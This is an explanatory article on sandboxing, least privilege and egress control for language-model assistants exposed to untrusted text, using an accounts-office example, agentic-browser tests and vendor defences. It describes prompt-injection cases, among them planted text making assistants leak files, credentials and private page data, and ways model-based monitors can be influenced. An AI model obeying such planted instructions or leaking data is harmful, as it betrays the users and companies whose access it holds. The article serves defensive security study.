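# Sandboxing and least privilege for language models that read untrusted input inside corporate networks

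## What does it mean to contain an assistant that reads unchecked text?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and by itself it can do nothing else. Companies turn it into an *assistant* by connecting it to tools and company data, so that it can search a mailbox, open files, query a database or send messages on an employee's behalf. Much of what an assistant reads is *untrusted input*, meaning any text, image or file that someone outside the company could have written or altered, such as customers' emails, web pages, CVs and invoices.

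An assistant that reads unchecked text is exposed to *prompt injection*, which is content that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it as one. Nobody has found a way to rule this out inside the model, so security engineers have gone back to the older idea of letting the unreliable part run but limiting what it can reach. Containment can work even when the assistant is tricked, as long as the attacker gains very little from it.

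### One morning's email

An employee in the accounts department asks an assistant to go through the morning's email, match the invoices to open orders and deal with the replies. The assistant can read her mailbox and the shared finance folder, look up and edit supplier records, and send mail from her address. An attacker wrote one of the forty messages that came in overnight, and it looks like a routine query from a supplier.

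The software around the model first assembles the model's *context*, a single block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the employee's request. The model continues this text with a *tool call*, a short structured request to fetch the new messages. Ordinary code carries out the call under the employee's login and pastes the forty messages into the context below her request. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the attacker's words are now in the same block of text as the developer's and the employee's.

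The model then continues the text again, and if the planted passage looks enough like an instruction that belongs to the job, the next tool call may do what the attacker wants. It might open a file that no invoice requires, change the bank account number on a supplier's record, or send a message outside the company. The surrounding code runs this call the same way it ran the first one. The finance system receives a well-formed request from a valid session, on behalf of a user who has the right to make it, and logs the request under that user's name.

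The attacker never had a password. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several American universities, describes a general threat model in which the adversary controls or influences some of the web pages, documents or tool outputs that the assistant encounters. The adversary doesn't need access to the model's internals or an earlier break-in to the parts of the system that enforce security. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds the assumption that the user and her requests are honest, which excludes dishonest clerks and stolen laptops. The attacker seems to be in a weak position, but the attack takes little effort, since anyone can write to an accounts department and try again the next day with different wording.

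### Why a database could get a boundary and a model has not

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases, because both mix trusted and untrusted content. SQL is the standard language for database commands. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name, and the program behind the page inserts that name directly into a SQL command. The database parses the whole command together, so any SQL syntax in the "name" is treated as part of the command.

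Programmers fixed this with the *prepared statement*, also called a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name. The database parses the command and settles its structure, and then the program sends the name separately to fill the slot. Whatever characters the name contains, it can't change the command, because the parsing is already over.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against assuming that this success would carry over to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, explained that a fix can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database because the engine handles them differently. A language model has no separate slot for data. It takes in one stream of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the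 next one. Developers can make attacks harder by wrapping an email in markers that label it as data, or by training the model to rank their instructions above anything in the email. But the markers are also tokens, and training makes the model tend to follow that ranking without the guarantee that a database rule provides. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

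That argument is about guarantees, so it is compatible with low failure rates. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an automatic check on their actions. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of about four in a thousand, and real attackers do not choose their attempts at random.

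A perfect separator would also leave two problems. First, assistants should often follow instructions they come across. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to summarise a software issue, which finds that the issue depends on another one and sensibly reads both. In the accounts office, a supplier who writes "please quote our reference number in your reply" is giving an instruction, and a good assistant follows it. Second, the data may be false. An invoice with the wrong bank account number contains no instruction, but an assistant that copies the number into a payment record still does what the attacker wanted.

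### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this pattern, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers using a compiler, the program that translates source code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named that file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

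The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's inability to keep apart its two sources of authority, the person who ran it and the licence that came with it. Banning particular file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. He favoured using a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

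The accounts assistant is a deputy of the same sort. It holds the employee's authority and takes direction from whatever text it reads. It is a harder case than the compiler because a model's tool call carries no reliable record of whose text prompted it, whereas Hardy's programmers knew whose authority each write should use and only lacked a way to express it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to its tools could do. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

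He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This would be drastic in the accounts office. The stranger who wrote the planted message has no right to see the finance folder, so an assistant with that message in its context should have none either. Yet nearly all the mail in an accounts department comes from outsiders, and nobody can match an invoice to an order without looking at the orders. The rule identifies the problem correctly, but to work with it, designers have to find some way to divide up the job.

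### What the attacker may be after

Willison identifies three conditions that must all hold for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry the data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Moving private data to a place an attacker can read is called *exfiltration*. A mailbox comes close to supplying all three conditions by itself, since it holds confidential correspondence, accepts text from anyone and sends messages out.

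Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft. Willison thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove, though it can be hard to see all of it. In May 2026 he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent send email to its own user's inbox without approval. The messages stayed inside the company, but they could contain images from external websites. Opening one made the user's mail program contact those sites, which was enough to leak links to the user's files.

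The three conditions do not describe every attack. Someone who wants a payment redirected has no need to receive any data. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, already sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use, and noted that an intruder can modify information without ever seeing it. For an assistant it makes sense to keep the first two and let the second cover most of the third, since a deleted inbox is also an unauthorised change. Assistants that keep notes or pass work to one another need a further goal. That gives:

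1. No secret leaves. Private data does not reach anyone without a right to it.
2. No unauthorised change is made. Payments, records, permissions and sent messages stay as the company's own people intended.
3. A compromise does not spread or persist. Whatever the planted text achieves ends with the task, and does not carry over into later sessions, other assistants or colleagues' files.

A flaw in the ChatGPT app for Mac shows why containment should separately address what an assistant remembers between conversations. The app had a memory feature that stored a user's preferences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how text planted in a document or website could write into that memory and make the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Zhang and colleagues propose a design to prevent this. A fresh agent handles each task, receives only the data that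 task needs, and disappears when the task is done, while a separate agent that never communicates directly with outsiders keeps the long-term profile.

A measure that serves one goal can leave the others unmet. An assistant that is deleted after ten minutes can still send a contract outside the company in that time. An assistant with no route to the internet can still put a false account number in a supplier's record, and the company's own payment run will then send money to that account.

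### Walls, permissions and a checkpoint

The engineering vocabulary for containment is about fifty years old. A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary around a program that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes an untrusted application running in a highly controlled environment with only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Web browsers are the everyday example, and their same-origin policy stops one website from reading or acting on another's content. A sandbox could prevent any program the accounts assistant runs from reaching the rest of the employee's disk. It would not determine which supplier records the assistant may edit, because the company connected the assistant to those records so that it could edit them.

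Containing the assistant requires *least privilege*, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it suits a component that will sometimes go wrong. For this morning's task, the assistant needs permission to read open orders and new mail and to write draft replies. It does not need permission to change bank details, and it probably does not need permission to send anything before the employee has looked at it.

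A *reference monitor* then has to enforce the list. This is ordinary code outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy. The idea comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even if one of them was malicious. Anderson's panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for its designers to be sure that their analysis and tests were complete. The panel ruled out GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, under the last requirement because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

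A language model, with its billions of learned numbers, fails that test by a wide margin. Christodorescu and colleagues object to having a second model judge the first one's actions, because a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves the attacker the other 1% to look for. In 2025 they complained that many agent systems had in effect put the model inside the *trusted computing base*, the set of components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which has several of the same authors, moves the model outside this base, where an operating system would put any unknown program. The base then consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor. As long as enforcement works and the policy keeps its meaning, engineers can narrow the set of permitted actions without re-allowing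 any they had already blocked, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

However, the monitor's protection depends on its policy. In the accounts office, it can refuse every change to bank details. A reply that goes to a genuine supplier at the right address but contains another customer's prices is much harder to catch, because the assistant was correctly allowed both to read the price list and to write to the supplier. Catching the combination requires information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and limits where labelled data may go.

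### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a program someone else wrote and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that a customer who gets wrong results at least has those results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The same is true in the accounts office, where a redirected payment is discovered when the real supplier complains, but a copied contract prompts no such complaint.

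He then listed the ways the service can leak data. It can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message to another program. It can hide information in the bill for its work, which is a legitimate channel that has to exist. It can also open and close shared files in a pattern that another program watches, or vary the load on the machine so that an accomplice can read the signal from the computer's speed. Some of these are *covert channels*, routes that nobody built to carry information.

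A program cannot leak data if it remembers nothing between uses and never calls another program. Lampson judged this total isolation "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He instead let a confined program call others, provided each is either trusted or also confined. Confinement guarantees that a program cannot leak data, but Lampson acknowledged that some programs that work unconfined might fail when confined.

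Unlike Lampson's service, which was suspect from the start, an assistant becomes suspect when it reads the wrong message, and no one can tell in advance which message that will be. His treatment of the bill still applies. He wrote that restricting the bill's form can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, which a customer may be willing to accept if eliminating it would be too expensive. The accounts assistant's equivalent of the bill is its reply to the supplier. If it must choose among eight fixed replies and cannot control when or to whom they are sent, each message can carry at most three bits of stolen information. If it can write freely, a single email could contain the whole contract.

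## How much of the browser's security model carries over to a language model?

A web browser runs untrusted code in the same program where its user is logged in to her bank. It mostly does this safely, without having to work out which code is malicious. This makes the browser an obvious pattern for securing an assistant, which also takes in untrusted material while holding its user's access. The comparison has also become practical, because companies now offer *agentic browsers*, whose built-in assistants can read pages and often click and fill in forms.

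### How a browser runs strangers' code

A news page includes scripts, which are small programs from the publisher and usually from advertisers and other outside firms. Chrome runs them in a *renderer process*, which also draws the page. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps other programs from reading. The renderer runs in a sandbox, so it can't open the user's files or install software directly. It has to send requests to the more privileged *browser process*, which can refuse them. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain that many browsers had adopted this design about ten years earlier to stop malicious pages from installing malware through a bug in the code that draws them.

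The sandbox protects the device, while the *same-origin policy* protects one site's pages from another's. A page's origin is its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number, and a script can read or change content only from its own origin. If a user has an attacker's page and her bank's page open at the same time, the attacker's scripts cannot read her balance. The policy also applies when one page displays another in a *frame*, as shops do with payment forms and publishers do with advertisements.

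Until 2018, Chrome enforced much of the same-origin policy inside the renderer, where pages from several sites could share a process. An attacker who took over the renderer through a bug could skip the checks. Spectre, an attack disclosed that year, needed no browser bug. An ordinary script could use it to read off-limits memory by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

*Site isolation*, which Google was already building, deals with both problems by giving each site its own renderer process. The browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to and denies it access to other sites' cookies (the tokens that keep a user logged in), saved passwords, and most documents. According to the *Site Isolation Design Document* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the feature became the default in version 67 on desktop for all sites, and in version 77 on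 Android for sites that users log in to.

Building site isolation took five years and about 450,000 lines of code, because many features were written for pages that ran in a single process. Even searching for a word on a page had to be redesigned. The browser process now collects partial results from several renderers, and must not reveal to one site whether the word appeared in another site's frame. The effect on users was small. Reis and colleagues measured 9–13% more memory use and page loads that were less than 2.25% slower. In the six months after launch, the Chrome team received two reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, down from nine in the previous six months, and site isolation mitigated both.

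### What changes when strangers send text

To copy the browser's security model, an assistant would need a counterpart for each part of it. The source of a piece of text would correspond to the origin, the context window to the process, a tool call to a web request, and the user's approval of an action to a click. All four matches are loose, and the first two fail badly.

In the accounts office, the browser receives all forty overnight messages from the company's own mail server, so they all have the same origin. Treating them as one origin was good enough for human readers, because webmail programs strip scripts from messages and text without a script can't do anything. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that such filters miss prompt injection, since the attacker needs only plain text. An assistant that reads the text can send requests, even though the text itself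 can't.

The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a direct message on Instagram in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. When the user asked for a summary of her page or her latest message, the assistant leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. The leak could go through Instagram's own chat, in which case the data would never leave Instagram's origin and even a perfectly enforced same-origin policy would allow the whole attack.

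Ordinary web pages have the same problem. Outside firms supply content on 92% of pages, and the browser treats any script a page includes, and anything that script writes, as the page's own content. Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages, and found that the browser's standard attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the page's owner.

Browsers can isolate websites from each other by running them in separate processes, but a model's context window has no such isolation between the pages it holds. Once an assistant has read a page from the user's bank and then one from an untrusted site, the browser cannot control how the model combines them.

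The assistant also has more power than a script on a web page. A script on an attacker's page may be able to trigger a request to the user's bank, but the same-origin policy keeps it from reading the reply. An assistant working in the user's logged-in browser can read the reply and then click buttons on the bank's site. Browsers have long treated a click as evidence that a person is present, for example before they let a page open a pop-up window. As Iqbal notes, a click is weak evidence of this when the assistant does the clicking.

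### Tests on seven agentic browsers

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how far seven products followed the same-origin policy. They built pages on two domains, each listing a different animal that someone called Alice likes: cats on the main page, horses on a page inside a frame, and koalas on a page in another tab. They then asked each assistant which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the assistant had read the frame. Other pages tested whether the assistant could see hidden text, read what the user had typed, or act on an instruction written on the page.

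| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed text at the user's request | Typed text because the page contained an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | with permission | with permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | yes | no |
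| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | yes, except passwords | no |

The products that could do the most for the user were also the ones that read across origins. The other four did not read frames from any origin, including the page's own, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, can also run its own scripts inside any page, an ability that none of the others showed.

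Reading across origins becomes dangerous when outsiders can also steer the assistant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode. A page they controlled contained a frame from another origin, and when the user asked for a summary, the assistant read the frame and gave its contents to the page's owner. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame obtaining the contents of the page around it. The reverse attack is probably more worrying, because many ordinary pages carry advertisements in frames, whereas sensitive sites often refuse to appear in frames or appear there without the user's login. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy in effect becomes only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

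The researchers found the preconditions for the same theft in Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini. Their simple injection did not work on those three, but they had not set out to develop a better one.

A related weakness is that a false statement on a malicious site could enter an assistant's memory without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet drew on past conversations and pages to correctly list seven animals that Alice likes. The researchers give the example of an assistant that remembers the phone number on a fake bank page and later passes it on as the real one.

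All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press.

The tests recorded what each assistant did, so they may miss things it could do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a "yes" after one success and a "no" after at least three more failed attempts. A "no" might mean that the software never gives the model the frame's contents, in which case no wording can extract them. It might also mean only that the model was trained to refuse, in which case a cleverer attack could succeed. They could tell which was true for Firefox, because its chat window displays the text sent to the model, and that text omits the frames. Atlas without Agent Mode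 sometimes included frame contents in early trials and later stopped, which suggests a trained refusal. In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On the accompanying web page, they advise caution and warn particularly against Claude for Chrome.

OpenAI's objection became much weaker a few months later. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested what happens when a user has the assistant do a job on a page with private data, such as a bank or HR portal, and then moves on to a page where an attacker can write, such as a discussion thread or a form. Hand-written injections made Atlas copy the private data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs. The pages were imitations, and the testers had to operate Atlas by hand, so they made only three runs for each pair of page types, too few to compare the pairs.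 The 150 runs together are enough to establish that the attack works.

They also found leaks with no attacker present. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, they placed the private page in a frame and asked the assistant to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on the outer page. The private data ended up in the box every time. They saw no leaks when the assistant visited the two pages one after the other with no injected text.

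### Rebuilding the boundary

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the chat context, outside companies' servers (including the model provider's), the sites the user browses (each its own zone), and the wider internet. It classifies the ways data can cross between them. An outsider's text can enter the context, and so can private data from a site where the user is logged in. Data can leave the context in a request to the internet. These three crossings make up Willison's trifecta. In the remaining class, data moves from the context back into the user's own browsing. In one demonstration, the assistant silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where she might have entered private information, believing the account was hers.

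To control these paths, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would list every origin whose content has entered the conversation, treating each file as a separate origin. The assistant could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed origin if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output. Ordinary code could easily enforce this rule, but it would stop the job in the accounts office almost at once. One invoice and one page from the order system make two origins, so the assistant could not save the match it had found.

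A looser rule has to work out which sources contributed to a piece of text. SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, labels everything the assistant reads by origin. When the assistant is about to write on a page, SOPGuard checks whether the text derives from another origin and, if so, asks the user to confirm. It has the model identify which earlier items it used, because giving every output the labels of everything read so far would cause constant false alarms. In the main tests, SOPGuard removed all the violations without detectably reducing the number of completed tasks, and runs took 2.07–5.79% longer.

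But SOPGuard's check depends on a model's judgement about where text came from, which an attacker can try to influence through the text. When Wang and colleagues tried attacks adapted to this defence, the violation rate rose slightly, and they accept that stronger attacks may exist. SOPGuard does not meet Anderson's definition of a reference monitor, because a model that has read the attacker's text makes part of the decision.

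### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google instead limits which origins the assistant can use for a given task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists. The assistant can read from *read-only* origins, and can also click and type on *read-writable* ones. The browser doesn't show the model frames from any other origin. Data can then flow only from listed origins to writable ones, so a hijacked assistant can't send the contents of an unrelated logged-in site to a destination the attacker chooses. Chrome also limits the web addresses the model composes to known public ones, since an address can itself carry stolen data.

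The protection depends on how Chrome chooses the origins on its lists. The planning model, which reads web pages, proposes an origin, and a separate gating function decides whether it is relevant to the user's task. For new sites, the gate is a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that receives information about the proposed action but no unfiltered page content. A malicious page therefore cannot directly address the gate, but it can still influence what the planner proposes, and the gate may approve a harmful proposal that looks reasonable for the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

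The accounts assistant needs both the company's finance system and a supplier's portal for its task, so both would be on the lists, and the lists would not stop it from moving confidential prices from one to the other.

Google's first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome with Gemini reading a frame from another origin about two months after Parker's announcement. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August account of the design written for companies, Berschadski (2026) again describes limiting the assistant to relevant origins but does not mention a separate read-only set. Even the full design would have the attribution problem that Iqbal measured. It can hide an advertiser's frame, but text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the main page has the main page's origin and passes the check.

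### ceLLMate

An origin list gives the assistant access to either all of a site or none of it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, wanted rules about individual actions, such as letting an assistant comment on a software project but not delete it. Such rules are hard to enforce on clicks, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Blocking particular routes to a site did not work well either. When the researchers stopped an assistant from going directly to a website, it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

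The system ceLLMate enforces its rules on HTTP requests, one level below the user interface. Whatever the assistant clicks, the browser has to send the website a request before anything changes there, and that request usually has a stable meaning, such as "place this order". A browser extension acts as the reference monitor, intercepting every request and checking it against the policy in force.

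The sandbox needs to know what requests to a website mean, so each website needs an *agent sitemap*, which translates its requests into named actions. Meng and colleagues expect the site's own developers to write the sitemap. The developers, a company's administrators or a trusted third party would write a menu of policies, such as one allowing purchases up to a chosen amount. For each task, a language model that sees only the user's request and the menu picks the smallest set of policies that is enough for the task. The user confirms the choice, and the permissions stay fixed unless she changes them, so nothing the assistant reads later can widen them.

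Three leading models of the time selected exactly the right policies in more than 94% of tasks on shopping, travel and software development sites. They filled in details such as spending limits less reliably, with 81–97% correct on the 32 shopping tasks that needed them. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts instead of relying on tricking a model. The scripts behaved like a completely hijacked assistant on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and tried to steal access tokens or delete projects. The active policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. Loading a series of pages took 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300.

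Every attack in the test needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the perfect score confirms only that the enforcement code works, even if the attacker controls the model completely. That guarantee is stronger than SOPGuard's, but it does not cover the misuse of permitted actions. If the assistant may post comments, ceLLMate does not examine what they contain. It also does not track where data came from, so a secret from one permitted page can be posted in a comment on another.

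The sitemaps may be a greater obstacle than the code. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the scheme burdens web developers, and Iqbal observes that websites adopt even established security features slowly and incompletely. A company is in a better position with its own systems, because its administrators could describe the finance application once and prohibit changes to bank details for every assistant in the accounts office. They would still have to wait for suppliers to describe their own portals, or write those descriptions themselves.

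### The copying that browsers left to people

Browser isolation may do little to limit websites only because they rarely need each other's data. An assistant is useful because it combines sources, so the same isolation would limit it far more. Google's own examples support the claim about assistants. Berschadski describes one that logs in to several billing platforms, retrieves the invoices and reconciles them, and Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) mentions planning a family trip by comparing airline and hotel sites.

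The claim about websites is less accurate, because sites constantly use each other's material and the browser's rules allow it. A page can include scripts, style sheets and images from anywhere, and site isolation leaves those files unprotected. Its filter for sensitive documents lets a file through when the file's type is uncertain, because Reis and colleagues did not want to break existing pages. Site isolation was practical to deploy partly because it exempted the sharing that the web already depended on.

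Long before assistants existed, people also needed to combine data from different sites, and they did it by comparing two tabs and copying a number from one to the other. Wang and colleagues point out that the same-origin policy applies to automated transfers and has never covered what a user copies by hand. The browser needed no rule for whether an order number belonged in a particular form, because the user decided. An assistant automates this copying, and the browser's security model offers little guidance on it because it left that decision to the user.

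Some kinds of isolation may reduce a model's usefulness only slightly. Iqbal's own system, INTACT, comes close to site isolation for a language model. It shows the model one element of a page at a time, so that text in one element can't affect the decision about another. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The separation disrupted only 3.7% of tasks. However, INTACT deals with one page at a time, and the loss of usefulness is likely to be greater for a job that reconciles records from three systems.

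Tasks that combine information also often read from many sources but write to only a few. Planning a trip means reading many public pages and entering private details on one or two, which suits Chrome's separate lists for reading and writing. Matching invoices to orders is harder, because the assistant has to consider a stranger's text and confidential records together. But the result goes into the company's own finance system, and nothing has to leave the company until someone answers the supplier. Restricting where the results may go would interfere with this job much less than separating its sources, though it would not catch a false bank account number.

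## Can blocking outbound connections keep company data inside?

Stolen data has to reach a place the attacker can read, usually through a network connection. *Egress control* restricts which outbound connections a program may make. With good rules, a company could let its assistant read a stranger's invoice alongside a confidential price list without leaking the prices.

An assistant that can browse the web but can't send email can still leak private data. When a program opens a web page or loads an image, it sends the server the full web address, and servers commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if an attacker gets a model to request an address containing private data, the attacker can read the data in the server's log.

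Egress control is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent cloud login keys to an outside server. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. A rule blocking the outbound request works regardless of who wrote the instruction.

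Checking the assistant's replies is a poor substitute for blocking outbound connections. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an assistant that automatically previews web links. Planted text made it send unintended requests about 89% of the time. The replies still looked normal, and checks on them missed 95% of the successful attacks.

### Four levels of control

The strictest rule is to give a program no network access. As long as the sandbox works, nothing running inside it can contact an attacker's server. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code's sandbox, where programs can read files and write in the project folder but can't go online. The assistant then asked for permission 84% less often. However, the rule covers only what runs inside the sandbox. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the assistant still needs a connection to the provider.

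A second option is to let the assistant read only cached web pages, which are copies the provider stored earlier. Opening a copy sends nothing to the attacker's server, so the assistant can't leak data through the web address it requests. Any text an attacker planted on the page before the provider copied it will still reach the model. The copies may also be out of date, and they don't normally include pages behind a login, such as a supplier's portal.

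An *allowlist* permits live connections to listed destinations and blocks all others. This stops an attacker from making the model connect directly to the attacker's own server. OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a listed address and end at an unlisted one. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, so people learn to click through them.

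The fourth level adds a check on credentials, the keys or tokens that identify the account a request belongs to. All traffic passes through a *proxy*, a program that can inspect each request before forwarding it. A simple proxy compares the destination with the allowlist. A stricter one also refuses requests that carry someone else's credentials, so an attacker can't make the assistant send files to the attacker's account at a permitted service.

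### How Lockdown Mode works

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 as an optional ChatGPT setting for organisations, and began extending it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June. It limits browsing to cached pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that ordinary software switches tools off and no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. If OpenAI can't guarantee a feature's safety in this way, it may disable the feature entirely, as it does with Agent Mode.

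OpenAI's Lockdown Mode targets only the last stage of a data theft, sending the data out. According to the help page *Lockdown Mode*, planted text can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and affect the model's answer.

Connected apps are harder to deal with than browsing, because each app may offer another way out. On personal and self-serve accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that a company manages, it does not automatically disable every app, since some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI ranks the options by the risk of a leak:

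| Risk | Action in a connected app |
|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing in an app the company does not trust |
| High | Writing in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result |
| Medium | Writing in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium | Reading from a trusted app |
| Medium | Searching an index that the company's administrators manage |

How likely a write is to leak data depends on who can see the result. A note on an internal order record may be visible only to the finance team, whereas a supplier can read a comment on its own portal. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data because it changes nothing, but it can supply the data that an attacker wants to steal.

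Reading from an untrusted app ranks as high as writing to it because a request to read also sends data, such as a search term. Willison describes an attack that Abi Raghuram demonstrated in September 2025 on the assistant in Notion, a note-taking and document program. The assistant's web search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, so planted text could make the assistant send a client list to an outside server as part of a "search".

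OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. Data might still get out through the apps an administrator has enabled, an unforeseen combination of features, or a new technique. The setting does not change ChatGPT's memory or conversation sharing. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which a company would have to configure separately using Codex's controls for permitted domains and types of web request.

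Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it relies on mechanisms that an attacker's prompts can't override. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting and suggests it for people such as executives and security teams. That description doesn't obviously include an accounts clerk, although her assistant reads strangers' messages all day and has access to the company's finances.

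### What an allowed domain permits

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop assistant for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders its user selects and connect to only a few domains. The allowed domains include the one for Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Anthropic's models, because Cowork can't work without it.

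In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which reported a leak through that permitted connection. The API also accepted file uploads for any Anthropic account. PromptArmor used text hidden in a document to make the assistant upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The proxy let the request through because its destination was approved.

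The flaw was older than Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged it but did not fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery in Claude Code to October 2025.

Anthropic later added a proxy inside the virtual machine. It forwards a request to the API only if the request carries the token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's once it reaches the servers.

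Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain allows every function that the assistant can reach through it. Anthropic allowed one domain so that Cowork could consult a model, but the same entry also let Cowork send files to strangers. In the accounts office, the company's mail server would have to be on the list. If the list specifies only the server, the assistant can email anyone, so a useful rule would restrict the recipients.

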